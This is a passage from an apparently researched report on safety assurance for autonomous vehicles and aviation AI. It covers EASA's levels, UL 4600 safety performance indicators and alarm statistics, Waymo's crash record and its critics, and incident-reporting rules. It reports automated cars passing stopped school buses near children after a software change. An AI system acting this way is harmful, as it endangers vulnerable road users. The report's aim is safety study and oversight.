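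This problem is more serious in aviation because the targets are more demanding. For airliners, a catastrophic failure should normally occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this directly, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to fly that many hours.

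For conventional software, aviation authorities rely on the rigour of its development, including the chain of requirements, rather than a measured failure rate. If a learned component breaks that chain, test flights can't make up for it. The developer has to provide a different kind of evidence or limit the harm the component can do, for example by having conventional software check its output.

### EASA's levels and assurance objectives

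EASA classifies AI by how it shares work with people. The last column of this table shows how a hypothetical runway-recognition system might fit each level.

| Level | What the AI does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, without direct user interaction or a link to decisions | Sorts old landing videos for an archive |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Shows the pilot where the runway is |
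| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight | Steers the approach while the pilot oversees it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands a cargo aircraft that has no pilot |

The level describes the human's role, but the amount of evidence should also reflect the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. A Level 1 display that a pilot depends on in fog could need much stronger evidence than one used only on clear days.

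EASA groups its expectations under AI assurance, transparency, human oversight, and ethics. Under AI assurance, the developer must show that the system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain. The evidence covers requirements, data selection and labelling, verification, robustness tests, software version control, and monitoring in use. It also connects to the aircraft's safety assessment. Much of this resembles AMLAS. EASA's concept paper for Level 1 and 2 machine learning also includes objectives for mitigating safety risks and provisions on staff competence.

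For the runway system, the developer would state which airports and weather it covers and what pilots must not use it for. An assessor should then ask how many different runways appear in the test data. If 200,000 images come from only 30 runways, even a perfect result shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the system fails on fewer than about one runway in ten. This estimate assumes that the 30 are a random sample of the runways where the system will be used.

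EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little. It expects the person to have a realistic role, suitable training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover. UL 4600 largely leaves human performance to other standards, so these expectations would be new to a car developer who has used only UL 4600.

### The status of the aviation documents

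Most of this framework is still guidance or a proposal. EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper in March 2024 and a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026. On 10 November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications in NPA 2025-07, which responds to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add these general specifications to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of the work lasting until 2027.

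The AI Act affects aviation indirectly. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. A developer applying for certification now should therefore agree early with EASA on what evidence the agency will accept.

The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint standard for aeronautical products that use machine learning, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The drafts keep the existing standards for aircraft systems and conventional software, and add a separate process for the learned part that covers requirements, data management, model design and verification. Road vehicle developers make a similar division when they use ISO/PAS 8800 alongside ISO 26262.

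EASA's September 2026 paper does not include the joint standard among its documents and activities. Before relying on it, a developer should check the current edition with the publishers and ask EASA whether it accepts that edition as a way to show compliance.

The same paper describes AI assistance for aircrew and air traffic controllers as an area being explored. It gives no example of a certified learned system and no trial results, so it can't show how much evidence has been enough in practice.

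### How the two fields compare

| | Machinery in the EU | Aircraft in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The maker, with a notified body for certain learned safety functions | A public authority, with EASA certifying aircraft designs |
| Main evidence | Risk assessment, technical file, standards applied and tests on a sample machine | Evidence about requirements, data, training and human factors, tied to the aircraft's safety assessment |
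| Learning in service | Allowed if the changes can't lead to a hazardous situation | Outside EASA's 2024 guidance, which assumes a model frozen before approval |
| Legal position | Binding from January 2027, with further AI requirements due by August 2028 | Guidance and proposed specifications |

Robot makers have a clear legal procedure to follow but few AI standards to apply. Aircraft developers have more detailed guidance on learned components, but the proposed specifications could change before they finish a project. Robot makers could use EASA's questions about data and operating limits to prepare their technical files, though no machinery law requires this.

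The fields differ most on learning in service. A warehouse robot is allowed to learn to avoid an aisle that is crowded at noon, but it must not learn to brake later because its last thousand encounters ended safely. The manufacturer has to set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment and prevent any learned change that could create a hazard. The simplest way is to put the minimum stopping distance in conventional software that the learned part can't alter.

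Freezing the model makes the assessor's work easier, because the version in use is the one the assessor examined. If a robot keeps learning, testing a sample in the laboratory shows only how it behaves at that stage. The notified body should therefore try to make the robot exceed its limits, for example by feeding it months of recorded encounters in which late braking did no harm, and then check that it still stops in time.

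## Monitoring safety claims after release

Assessors and authorities judge a safety case on evidence available before release, but many of its claims are predictions about how the system will behave in use. The taxi company might have assumed that remote operators would always answer within a minute, or that hardly anyone in the city rides an electric unicycle. Such an assumption can be wrong from the first day or become wrong later, and the claim that depends on it then fails even if nobody has changed the taxi.

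UL 4600 therefore requires the company to keep checking its safety case while the taxis are in use. The main tool for this is the safety performance indicator (SPI), a measurement with a set threshold. Crossing the threshold shows that a claim in the safety case may be false.

### What makes a measurement an SPI

Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, wrote the definition that UL 4600 now uses. An SPI needs four things:

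- a metric, such as incidents per million kilometres or maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs
- evidence, meaning that the value comes from measurement and not from a theoretical calculation
- a threshold, so that comparing the two gives an answer of true or false
- a claim in the safety case that the answer supports or contradicts.

A measurement without a threshold or a claim is only a key performance indicator (KPI). Smooth cornering is a KPI because passengers like it but it may have little to do with crashes. Even a measurement that sounds related to safety can be insufficient. If one camera misses 1 per cent of pedestrians, whether that is acceptable depends on what the other sensors catch and how much risk the safety case allows.

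SPIs can be leading or lagging. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as collisions. A leading indicator gives warning beforehand, such as the number of pedestrians that a single sensor misses. The taxi may still brake for every one of them because another sensor detects them, but it has lost some of its protection. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also highly recommends comparing the two kinds, so that the company can check whether its leading indicators predict crashes.

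Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can be false even while its SPI stays within the threshold. For instance, a count of collisions with pedestrians would stay at zero if the taxi often passed within inches of people but by luck never hit anyone.

### Building a monitor for one claim

The taxi company starts with an important claim that driving could contradict. Its answer to clause 8.4.1 left out how far away pedestrians were when the camera-based detector first found them. Suppose the company has since added the claim that late detections happen at most once per 10,000 kilometres. A detection is late if the taxi is already too close to stop when the detector first finds the pedestrian.

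Next, the company chooses what to measure. Most late detections don't end in a collision, because the pedestrian steps back or the radar triggers the brakes, so counting late detections gives far more data than counting collisions with pedestrians. The company has to define a late detection precisely, including the assumed braking rate and whether a person on the pavement counts.

The monitoring threshold comes from the safety claim, with an allowance for chance. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may fall within that rate or be the start of a trend, and only the history of the whole fleet can help to tell which.

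The data must come from a source that doesn't depend on the failing component. If the company counted late detections from the detector's own output, a pedestrian whom the detector never found would leave no record, so the worst failures would go uncounted. The company can instead use the laser sensor to trace each pedestrian's earlier positions and determine when the camera should have found them. People can also label a random sample of recordings, which would catch some of the cases that both sensors missed.

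In *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, Selva Kumar (2024) tried this kind of cross-checking in simulation. Two separately developed driving programs ran side by side, and a monitor compared their outputs against thresholds for object detection, position and planned path. The monitor identified hazards such as following another car too closely, but it also raised false alarms and missed some dangerous scenes. On one route both programs missed a bicycle, so the comparison could not reveal the mistake. On another route, the difference in object counts exceeded its threshold because one program had detected objects on the pavement. Selva Kumar concludes that developers need to tune the thresholds through testing, which is reasonable provided they don't simply raise a threshold until the alarms stop.

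Finally, the company names the person who responds to an alarm, because one sent to a shared inbox may go unanswered. It also decides what that person may do without approval. For late detections, the company could let its duty safety manager lower the fleet's top speed at once and require a decision on further limits within two days.

### How soon an alarm sounds

Suppose the fleet drives 50,000 kilometres a week. If late detections occur exactly as often as the claim allows, the company should expect five a week. The actual number will vary by chance, and if the events are independent it follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of 11 or more in a week is

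1 − e⁻⁵ (1 + 5 + 5²/2! + … + 5¹⁰/10!) ≈ 0.0137

so an alarm set at 11 would sound falsely about once in 73 weeks. If the true rate doubles to ten a week, the chance rises to 0.417, and the alarm sounds within about 2.4 weeks on average. Other settings trade false alarms against delay.

| Alarm sounds at | Average time between false alarms, at the permitted rate | Average time to an alarm after the rate doubles |
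|---|---|---|
| 6 or more a week | 2.6 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| 11 or more a week | 73 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| 14 or more a week | 27 years | 7.4 weeks |

If the alarm threshold were 6, there would be so many false alarms that everyone would soon ignore them. A threshold of 14 would almost never cause a false alarm, but the taxis would operate at twice the permitted rate for nearly two months before anyone noticed. A threshold of 11 is a sensible compromise for this claim. If late detections were more dangerous, the company might accept more false alarms.

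The fleet may normally do better than the claim requires, say 2.5 late detections a week. If that rate doubles, the claim still just holds and the alarm at 11 will usually stay silent for more than a year, although something has clearly gone wrong. A second warning level, set at seven, would detect the doubling in about four weeks and give a false alarm about once in 70 weeks.

A fleet-wide count can also hide a problem confined to certain conditions. Suppose a tenth of the driving takes place at night and the night-time rate triples, while the daytime rate stays at the permitted level. The expected total rises only from 5 to 6, and the alarm at 11 takes about 23 weeks to sound. A separate count for night driving, with an alarm at three, would take about five weeks and produce false alarms about as rarely. But 20 such counts would together produce a false alarm every three or four weeks,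 so the company has to limit how many it adds.

All these figures assume that events are independent. If one badly lit building site causes six late detections on the same evening, the alarm may sound even though the rest of the city is as safe as before. The company should therefore group events by place and cause before deciding what the alarm means. It still needs to deal with a dangerous building site, but routing vehicles around it may be enough.

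For an event 100 times rarer, such as a collision that injures a pedestrian, the claim would be at most one per million kilometres. At that rate, the fleet would have one every 20 weeks. To collect the same amount of evidence as before, the company would have to count over 100 weeks at a time, and an alarm at 11 would take about 240 weeks, or more than four and a half years, to detect a doubling. An alarm for two collisions in one week would take about four years. The company should certainly investigate every collision, but treating each one as an alarm would cause false alarms, because the claim permits a collision every 20 weeks. Doubling the rate adds only one more collision every 20 weeks, which is too little data for any statistical method to detect the change quickly.

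A larger fleet can detect a change in its crash rate sooner. Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At its published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it would average about 2.7 injury crashes a week. An alarm triggered by seven or more in a week would go off falsely about once a year and take about three and a half weeks to detect a doubling of the rate. By then, the doubling would have caused about nine extra injury crashes. Serious-injury crashes are too rare to monitor this way even at Waymo's scale, since they have happened about once every 90 million miles.

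### Checking the monitors and the response

A company can have many SPIs and still be watching the wrong things. Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for companies in the Volkswagen group, write out the argument that a developer implicitly makes when it relies on SPIs. The top claim is that the SPIs keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three smaller claims support it:

- The company has defined enough SPIs, including leading ones that give time to react, and keeps them up to date.
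- It collects violations dependably, analyses them in time and looks for the root cause of each.
- It responds adequately, by correcting the safety case, limiting operations or changing the system. Limits can range from a lower speed to grounding the fleet.

This argument can also have defeaters. Ratiu and colleagues list 11 challenges to it, including that a safety case may be too large to cover with SPIs, that nobody may find the cause of a violation, and that a response may come too late. They propose eight "meta-SPIs" to measure whether the monitoring itself works. For example, if a taxi injures someone and no indicator lower in the argument gave warning, the leading indicators were insufficient. If the same SPI is violated again before engineers have finished analysing the last violation, the team is overloaded and the company should take immediate precautions. Continued violations after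 a fix mean that the fix didn't work.

The meta-SPIs are easy to compute because they need only the dates and causes of past violations. Ratiu and colleagues present them as a starting point and had not yet tried them on a fleet. Some would also reveal problems too late. The first, for example, can show that warning signs were missing only after a loss has occurred. The taxi company could make it more useful by applying it to near misses as well.

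Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2026) describes how one robotaxi developer responds to monitoring results. Motional tracks leading and lagging indicators for its operations, organisation, product and workplace. When an indicator crosses its threshold or shows an unusual trend, staff judge whether the risk has risen and, where appropriate, enter it in a central risk register. A board of leaders from across the company decides whether to accept the remaining risk and approves or rejects software releases and deployments. Monitoring findings can also trigger a review of the safety case.

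This arrangement connects measurements to people with the power to act, a link that many monitoring plans leave vague. But because the board has such wide responsibilities, the people who accept a risk after an alarm may be the ones who approved the release. An assessor should ask Motional for its thresholds and for a list of every breach in the past year, with the dates of the breach and the decision, and what changed on the road. If there were no breaches, the assessor should check whether the thresholds were too loose.

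### Waymo's crash record against human drivers

SPIs mostly test detailed claims. The top-level claim of a safety case is usually something like "the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver", and crash records are the most direct test of it. Waymo has by far the most data. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026 with no human driver in the car, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area.

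| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles, with 95% interval | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses, to those counts. None of the intervals comes near the human benchmark. Even at the top of its interval, Waymo's rate of serious crashes would be about 85 per cent below the benchmark. The intervals account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for errors in the benchmark.

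Waymo made several choices in building that benchmark:

- It uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and leaves out freeways.
- It gives more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.
- It raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It makes no such correction for the other two outcomes.
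- It counts crashed vehicles and not crashes. Two cars that hit each other count as two, because each human driver had a crash.
- It includes all human drivers, drunk and distracted ones among them.

Correcting for unreported crashes raises the estimated reduction in injury crashes only from about 74 per cent to 82. Counting crashed vehicles is the right way to calculate the human crash rate, because a Waymo that collides with an ordinary car also counts once. Dividing the number of human crashes by the miles driven would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

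Including drunk drivers in the comparison is more debatable. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The comparison shows whether the service reduces injuries today, but not whether Waymo's cars match the competent and careful driver that the UN rules use as their standard.

Crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo are also missing, because police data leave out vehicles that were not hit. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which examines 78 of Waymo's more serious crash reports individually, describes an SUV driver who tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck. The truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's method would exclude such a crash even on a city street if nothing touched the Waymo. Reading individual reports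 is slow, but it can reveal dangers like this that a table of rates omits.

Deaths are too rare for Waymo to report separately. Its mileage has only just approached 275 million, the number of death-free miles the zero-failure calculation requires.

### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, checked Waymo's record by a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the operators' reports on 736 crashes of driverless and supervised vehicles from 2021 to 2024. They removed trivial crashes from the robotaxi figures instead of adding unreported crashes to the human figures. For each crash, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a well-known company's name.

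That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Waymo supplied the mileage, and no other company published enough data to allow a comparison.

The human benchmarks differ in some places. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably geographic, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use. Both studies found fewer injury crashes for Waymo in the city, by 76 per cent in one and 90 per cent in the other. Waymo's rate therefore appears to be lower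 than that of human drivers, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

The IIHS data provide little information about smaller groups. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this estimate is based on only three crashes. Its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, which is consistent with either a large improvement or a serious deterioration. Waymo's more recent figures are much more informative, with nine cyclist injury crashes compared with 65 expected from the benchmark.

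*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage data and can include every operator that reports to NHTSA. Turns across another vehicle's path accounted for less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. The method doesn't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall, so a company with an ordinary mix of crashes could still have far too many.

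Jang's study is most useful for identifying pitfalls in the federal data. Many driverless cars have nobody inside to be hurt. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes Jang compared, against 66 per cent of the human ones, but when the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44 per cent. Empty cars thus account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is good evidence that empty cars explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage in crash rates.

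Crash reports can also mislead because the operators write them. Jang used a language model to classify the reports and checked its answers against separately recorded data on which parts of the vehicles touched. In 26 crashes, these data showed the driverless car striking the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way because it tended to follow the operator's account. Teoh and colleagues also relied on operators' accounts to decide which vehicle struck the other, though people, not a model, read them. A developer that monitors its own fleet should take such facts from sensor records before reading anyone's description.

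Waymo and its checkers both pool miles from many software versions. Koopman told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that "when you make a big change to software, you might find new problems." Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group, and that recent miles dominate the total anyway. But UL 4600 requires a company to record which configuration its SPI data came from. If the whole fleet ran one version at 4 million miles a week, less than four weeks without a serious-injury crash would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the version beats the human benchmark for such crashes. Waymo could therefore publish at least some results by version.

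### What an average can hide

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) agree that a driverless car should cause less harm overall than a human driver, but argue that this is not enough. They imagine deaths falling by half while every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus, or pedestrian deaths falling by 90 per cent while all the remaining ones happen because the car rolls through stop signs. Few people would accept either outcome, because the first shifts risk onto a vulnerable group and in the second the car kills people by driving negligently.

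The law doesn't judge human drivers by averages either. A person who has saved a thousand lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want regulators and developers to treat a computer that runs a red light as they would a person who did so, with the manufacturer responsible.

They also describe a "risk subsidy". If a company fits automatic emergency braking to its cars and then adds a computer driver that is worse than a person, the cars may still be safer than the average vehicle on the road, which is older and lacks such braking. Anyone comparing the cars with that average would credit the computer driver with a benefit that came from the brakes. Identical software can also fail everywhere at once. A faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could cause many severe crashes in a day, and years of good data would not have predicted them.

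From September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses in Atlanta and Austin that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop signs out. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* describes dozens of videos, some recorded after Waymo had twice announced a fix. The Austin school district counted 24 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running. Waymo declined and told a television station that its cars had "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians" than human drivers.

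That average provides almost no information about safety around school buses. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the benchmark predicts 93 crashes that injure a pedestrian, and Waymo had seven. If one of the 93 would have happened beside a stopped school bus, and Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous there as human drivers, this would add about ten crashes to Waymo's total, which would still be 82 per cent below the benchmark.

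Koopman's own comparison is also weak, because it counts violations per car rather than per mile. Waymo had 24 violations and about 200 cars in Austin, a rate of 12 per cent, which he compares with roughly 1 per cent for the city's private cars. But robotaxis are on the road for most of the day. Waymo's fleet of somewhat more than 3,000 cars covered about 4 million miles a week, or some 1,300 miles per car, perhaps six times as much as a private car. On his figures, Waymo's cars in Austin might have broken this law about twice as often per mile as other drivers. That is much less than 12 times as often, but still far from the "exceptional driving performance" around school buses that Waymo said it was aiming for.

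Supporters of self-driving cars have several replies. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the cars by consistent data over millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". NetChoice, an industry group, argues for improving safety rather than seeking perfection, and notes that Waymo recalled its software and worked with the Austin schools on the school bus problem. If a city banned the cars over that problem and people drove those miles instead, more people would probably be hurt.

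The published data also count against part of Koopman and Widen's objection. Injury crashes fell by 93 per cent for pedestrians, 86 per cent for cyclists and 82 per cent for motorcyclists, so Waymo has not made its passengers safer by putting these groups as a whole at greater risk. On the risk subsidy, Waymo cites a joint study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared Waymo's insurance claims with those for cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Bodily injury claims were 90 per cent lower than for these newer cars and 92 per cent lower than for all cars. Better equipment therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

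Waymo's safety figures include every crash, regardless of fault, which also makes them more informative than some of its competitors'. Koopman and Widen recommend this approach, warning that a robotaxi that brakes oddly could be hit from behind twice as often as other cars without ever being blamed. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven cars, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Motional, by contrast, reports more than 2 million autonomous miles "without an at-fault incident", so readers cannot tell how many crashes there were.

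None of these replies addresses negligence in a particular situation, and Waymo doesn't really dispute the point. It says on its website that the crash comparison is not meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough, which it leaves to the safety case. The average is still the best evidence on whether the service as a whole reduces injuries. But Koopman's test is that a robotaxi should drive "at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver would" in any specific situation, so it requires a separate claim for each situation where the law or common sense requires a particular behaviour.

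Such claims can have their own SPIs. For school buses, the company would count each time a taxi passed a bus with its stop sign out. Careful drivers almost never do this, so the alarm would be set at one or two passes for the whole fleet, whether or not anyone was injured. The taxi's own log would be a poor source because a car that fails to recognise a stopped school bus will not record that it passed one. In Austin, the evidence came from cameras on the buses. The taxi company could ask every school district in its ODD for such recordings before it carries its first passenger.

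## Reporting incidents and correcting the fleet

A company may first learn that a released vehicle has a fault from a monitoring alarm, a police report or a lawyer's letter. It must then tell the authorities what happened, often before it knows the cause. It must also keep the fault from hurting anyone else, because every taxi running the same software probably has it.

### One incident from the log to the correction

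Suppose one of the company's taxis brakes hard because its detector misclassifies steam from a manhole as a pedestrian. A van behind swerves to avoid the taxi and knocks down a cyclist, who goes to hospital with a broken wrist. Nothing touches the taxi, so it drives on. Four days later, on a Tuesday, the van driver's insurer writes to the company.

The company must first save the data. An event data recorder, a device that keeps readings such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash, is normally triggered by an impact, so it may have kept nothing if there was none. The EU also requires driverless vehicles to log specified occurrences. Under the European Commission's rules, each entry gives the type, reason, date, position, time to within a second and software version. The log must resist tampering and remain readable if the main power fails. The Commission recommends room for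 2,500 entries, or about six months of use, after which new entries overwrite the oldest.

These entries don't show what the camera recorded, so the company needs its own rule to keep the sensor recordings from every hard-braking episode for several weeks. When the insurer's letter arrives, someone copies the recording to storage that can't be cleared automatically.

Next, the company classifies the event. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the federal order on crash reports, a vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything if its braking contributed, or is alleged to have contributed, to another vehicle's impact. Because the van struck a cyclist, the company has five calendar days to report.

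The five days start when the company has notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or an unverified claim. The letter came on Tuesday, so the report is due on Sunday, even though that is a weekend. A company that waits for its engineers to confirm the insurer's account will probably be late. The company should report what it knows and send an update by the 15th of the month after it learns anything materially new. Late or untruthful reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

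The engineers replay the recording and find that the detector's training data included very little steam. They search the fleet's records and find 14 similar episodes, none of which hurt anyone. Until they have a fix, the duty safety manager routes the taxis around the streets with steam vents. If nobody knew where the vents were, the manager might have to suspend the service on cold mornings.

Once the fix passes its tests, the company installs it on every taxi. If the fault is a safety defect, American law also requires a recall. Because no taxi has to visit a garage and the company has no outside owners to notify, the recall consists mainly of a public report on the defect, its history, the vehicles affected and the remedy. NHTSA can later use that report to check whether the remedy worked.

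Finally, the company amends its safety case, in which it had argued that false braking rarely leads to a rear-end collision. That may still be true, but the argument did not cover drivers who avoid the taxi and hit someone else. The company adds this hazard to its log and looks for other arguments that cover only collisions with the taxi.

### What the rules require

| | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | US Standing General Order |
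|---|---|---|---|
| Position in early December 2026 | In force | Adopted in June 2026; Regulation 185 not yet in effect | Third amendment in force since 16 June 2025 |
| Most urgent reports | Without delay: a collision with an injury needing medical assistance, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold | Manufacturers must monitor and report; the adopted text governs which events and how soon | Within five days: a crash with a death, hospital treatment, a struck pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment or a tow-away |
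| Other reports on single events | Within one month: driving outside the ODD, failing to reach a safe stop when necessary, or changing the system to deal with a significant new safety problem | As above | By the 15th of the next month: other crashes with damage above $1,000, and smaller ones if the vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved |
| Regular summary | Yearly, as rates per hour or kilometre | As above | None |
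| Who receives them | Approval and market surveillance authorities and the Commission; the yearly report goes to the authority that granted approval | The authorities responsible under Regulation 185, or under national law for GTR 26 | NHTSA |

The European Commission's 2026 amendment left the EU reporting duties unchanged. These duties refer to damage that "exceeds a certain threshold" but don't give a figure, so the taxi company should agree on a figure with its approval authority before launch.

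Regulation 185's deadlines may not match the EU's, so a company preparing for it should check the material on monitoring after deployment in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

The most important difference concerns dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. If a taxi runs a red light and hits nothing, the General Order doesn't require its operator to report it to NHTSA. In the EU, the operator might have to report within a month if it changed the software to correct a significant new safety problem.

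### The British monitoring framework

In 2022 the British research company TRL designed a fuller scheme for the UK's Department for Transport. TRL designed it for driverless shuttles and delivery pods with top speeds of 20 miles per hour, but intended it to extend to other vehicles (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022, *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*).

Under the scheme, the manufacturer explains in its safety case how it will monitor its claims, and the operator writes a second safety case for the particular service. Both parties watch for unsafe events after launch. They also use sources besides the vehicle's own records, since a vehicle can't record what it fails to detect. The manufacturer investigates each event and sends the regulator periodic summaries.

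Injury collisions require an immediate report, as they do elsewhere. Perren and colleagues would also require a report whenever an event shows that a safety case is no longer valid. The taxi company would then have to report the steam problem even if the van had missed the cyclist. This is a better trigger than damage or injury, but it depends on the company admitting that its safety case has failed. The framework therefore includes audits of the company's safety management system and allows criminal prosecution if a company misleads the regulator or withholds data.

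The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 put several of these ideas into law. It requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to publish reports, provides for inspectors to investigate incidents, and makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold it. Both the Act and TRL's framework drew on recommendations by the Law Commissions, the bodies that review the law in Britain. The Act leaves it to later regulations to set the details of what companies must report.

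### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

A robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled over with an injured pedestrian underneath it after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), calls the crash the most serious of the city's reported driverless-car incidents.

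Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. The firm's January 2024 report found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. At those meetings, staff played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging aloud, and a poor internet connection may have prevented some officials from seeing it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its statements to journalists and from its first written reports to NHTSA.

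The engineering consultancy Exponent, which examined the crash for the same review, found that the car had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and therefore tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to correct this.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. That conclusion calls for caution because Cruise commissioned the review. In November 2024 Cruise went further and admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 under a deal that deferred prosecution, having already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's Public Utilities Commission $112,500.

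Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, which was small for a company of its size. Losing its permits did far more damage. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended them three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise's own data showed the fault within hours, so better sensors or more indicators would not have prevented the false report. The taxi company can reduce the risk of a similar failure by having the person who writes an incident report watch the recording through to the car's final stop. Someone outside the legal and press teams should then compare the report with the recording. The public can't always make this comparison, because the General Order allows a company to ask NHTSA to keep confidential its narrative, the software version and whether the car was inside its ODD.

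### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after a software change, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. Software released on 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, incorrectly determined that they were blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

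Cities want robotaxis to stop blocking buses and fire engines, and the law requires cars to remain stopped for a school bus. Both aims are reasonable, but they had come into conflict. A safety case that handles them in separate branches can easily miss the conflict, as the taxi company found when it removed the timeout after a collision.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's field monitoring records a car slowing to 5 mph and then passing a bus, later identified as the first known case |
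| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo's monitoring recorded the fault before outsiders made it public. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report about one car, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). NHTSA says the car stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus and along its side, near students who were getting off. Because there was no crash, the General Order did not require Waymo to report the incident.

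The repair was finished 56 days after the first known case. Waymo's recall report lists 12 traffic citations for illegally passing school buses between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Citations undercount the problem, as the Austin school district alone had documented 19 incidents that NHTSA official Topka (2025) referred to in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email dated 24 November. She asked whether Waymo would suspend service at school travel times, as the district had requested. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused and considered its recent fixes sufficient.

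The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order a recall, described one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

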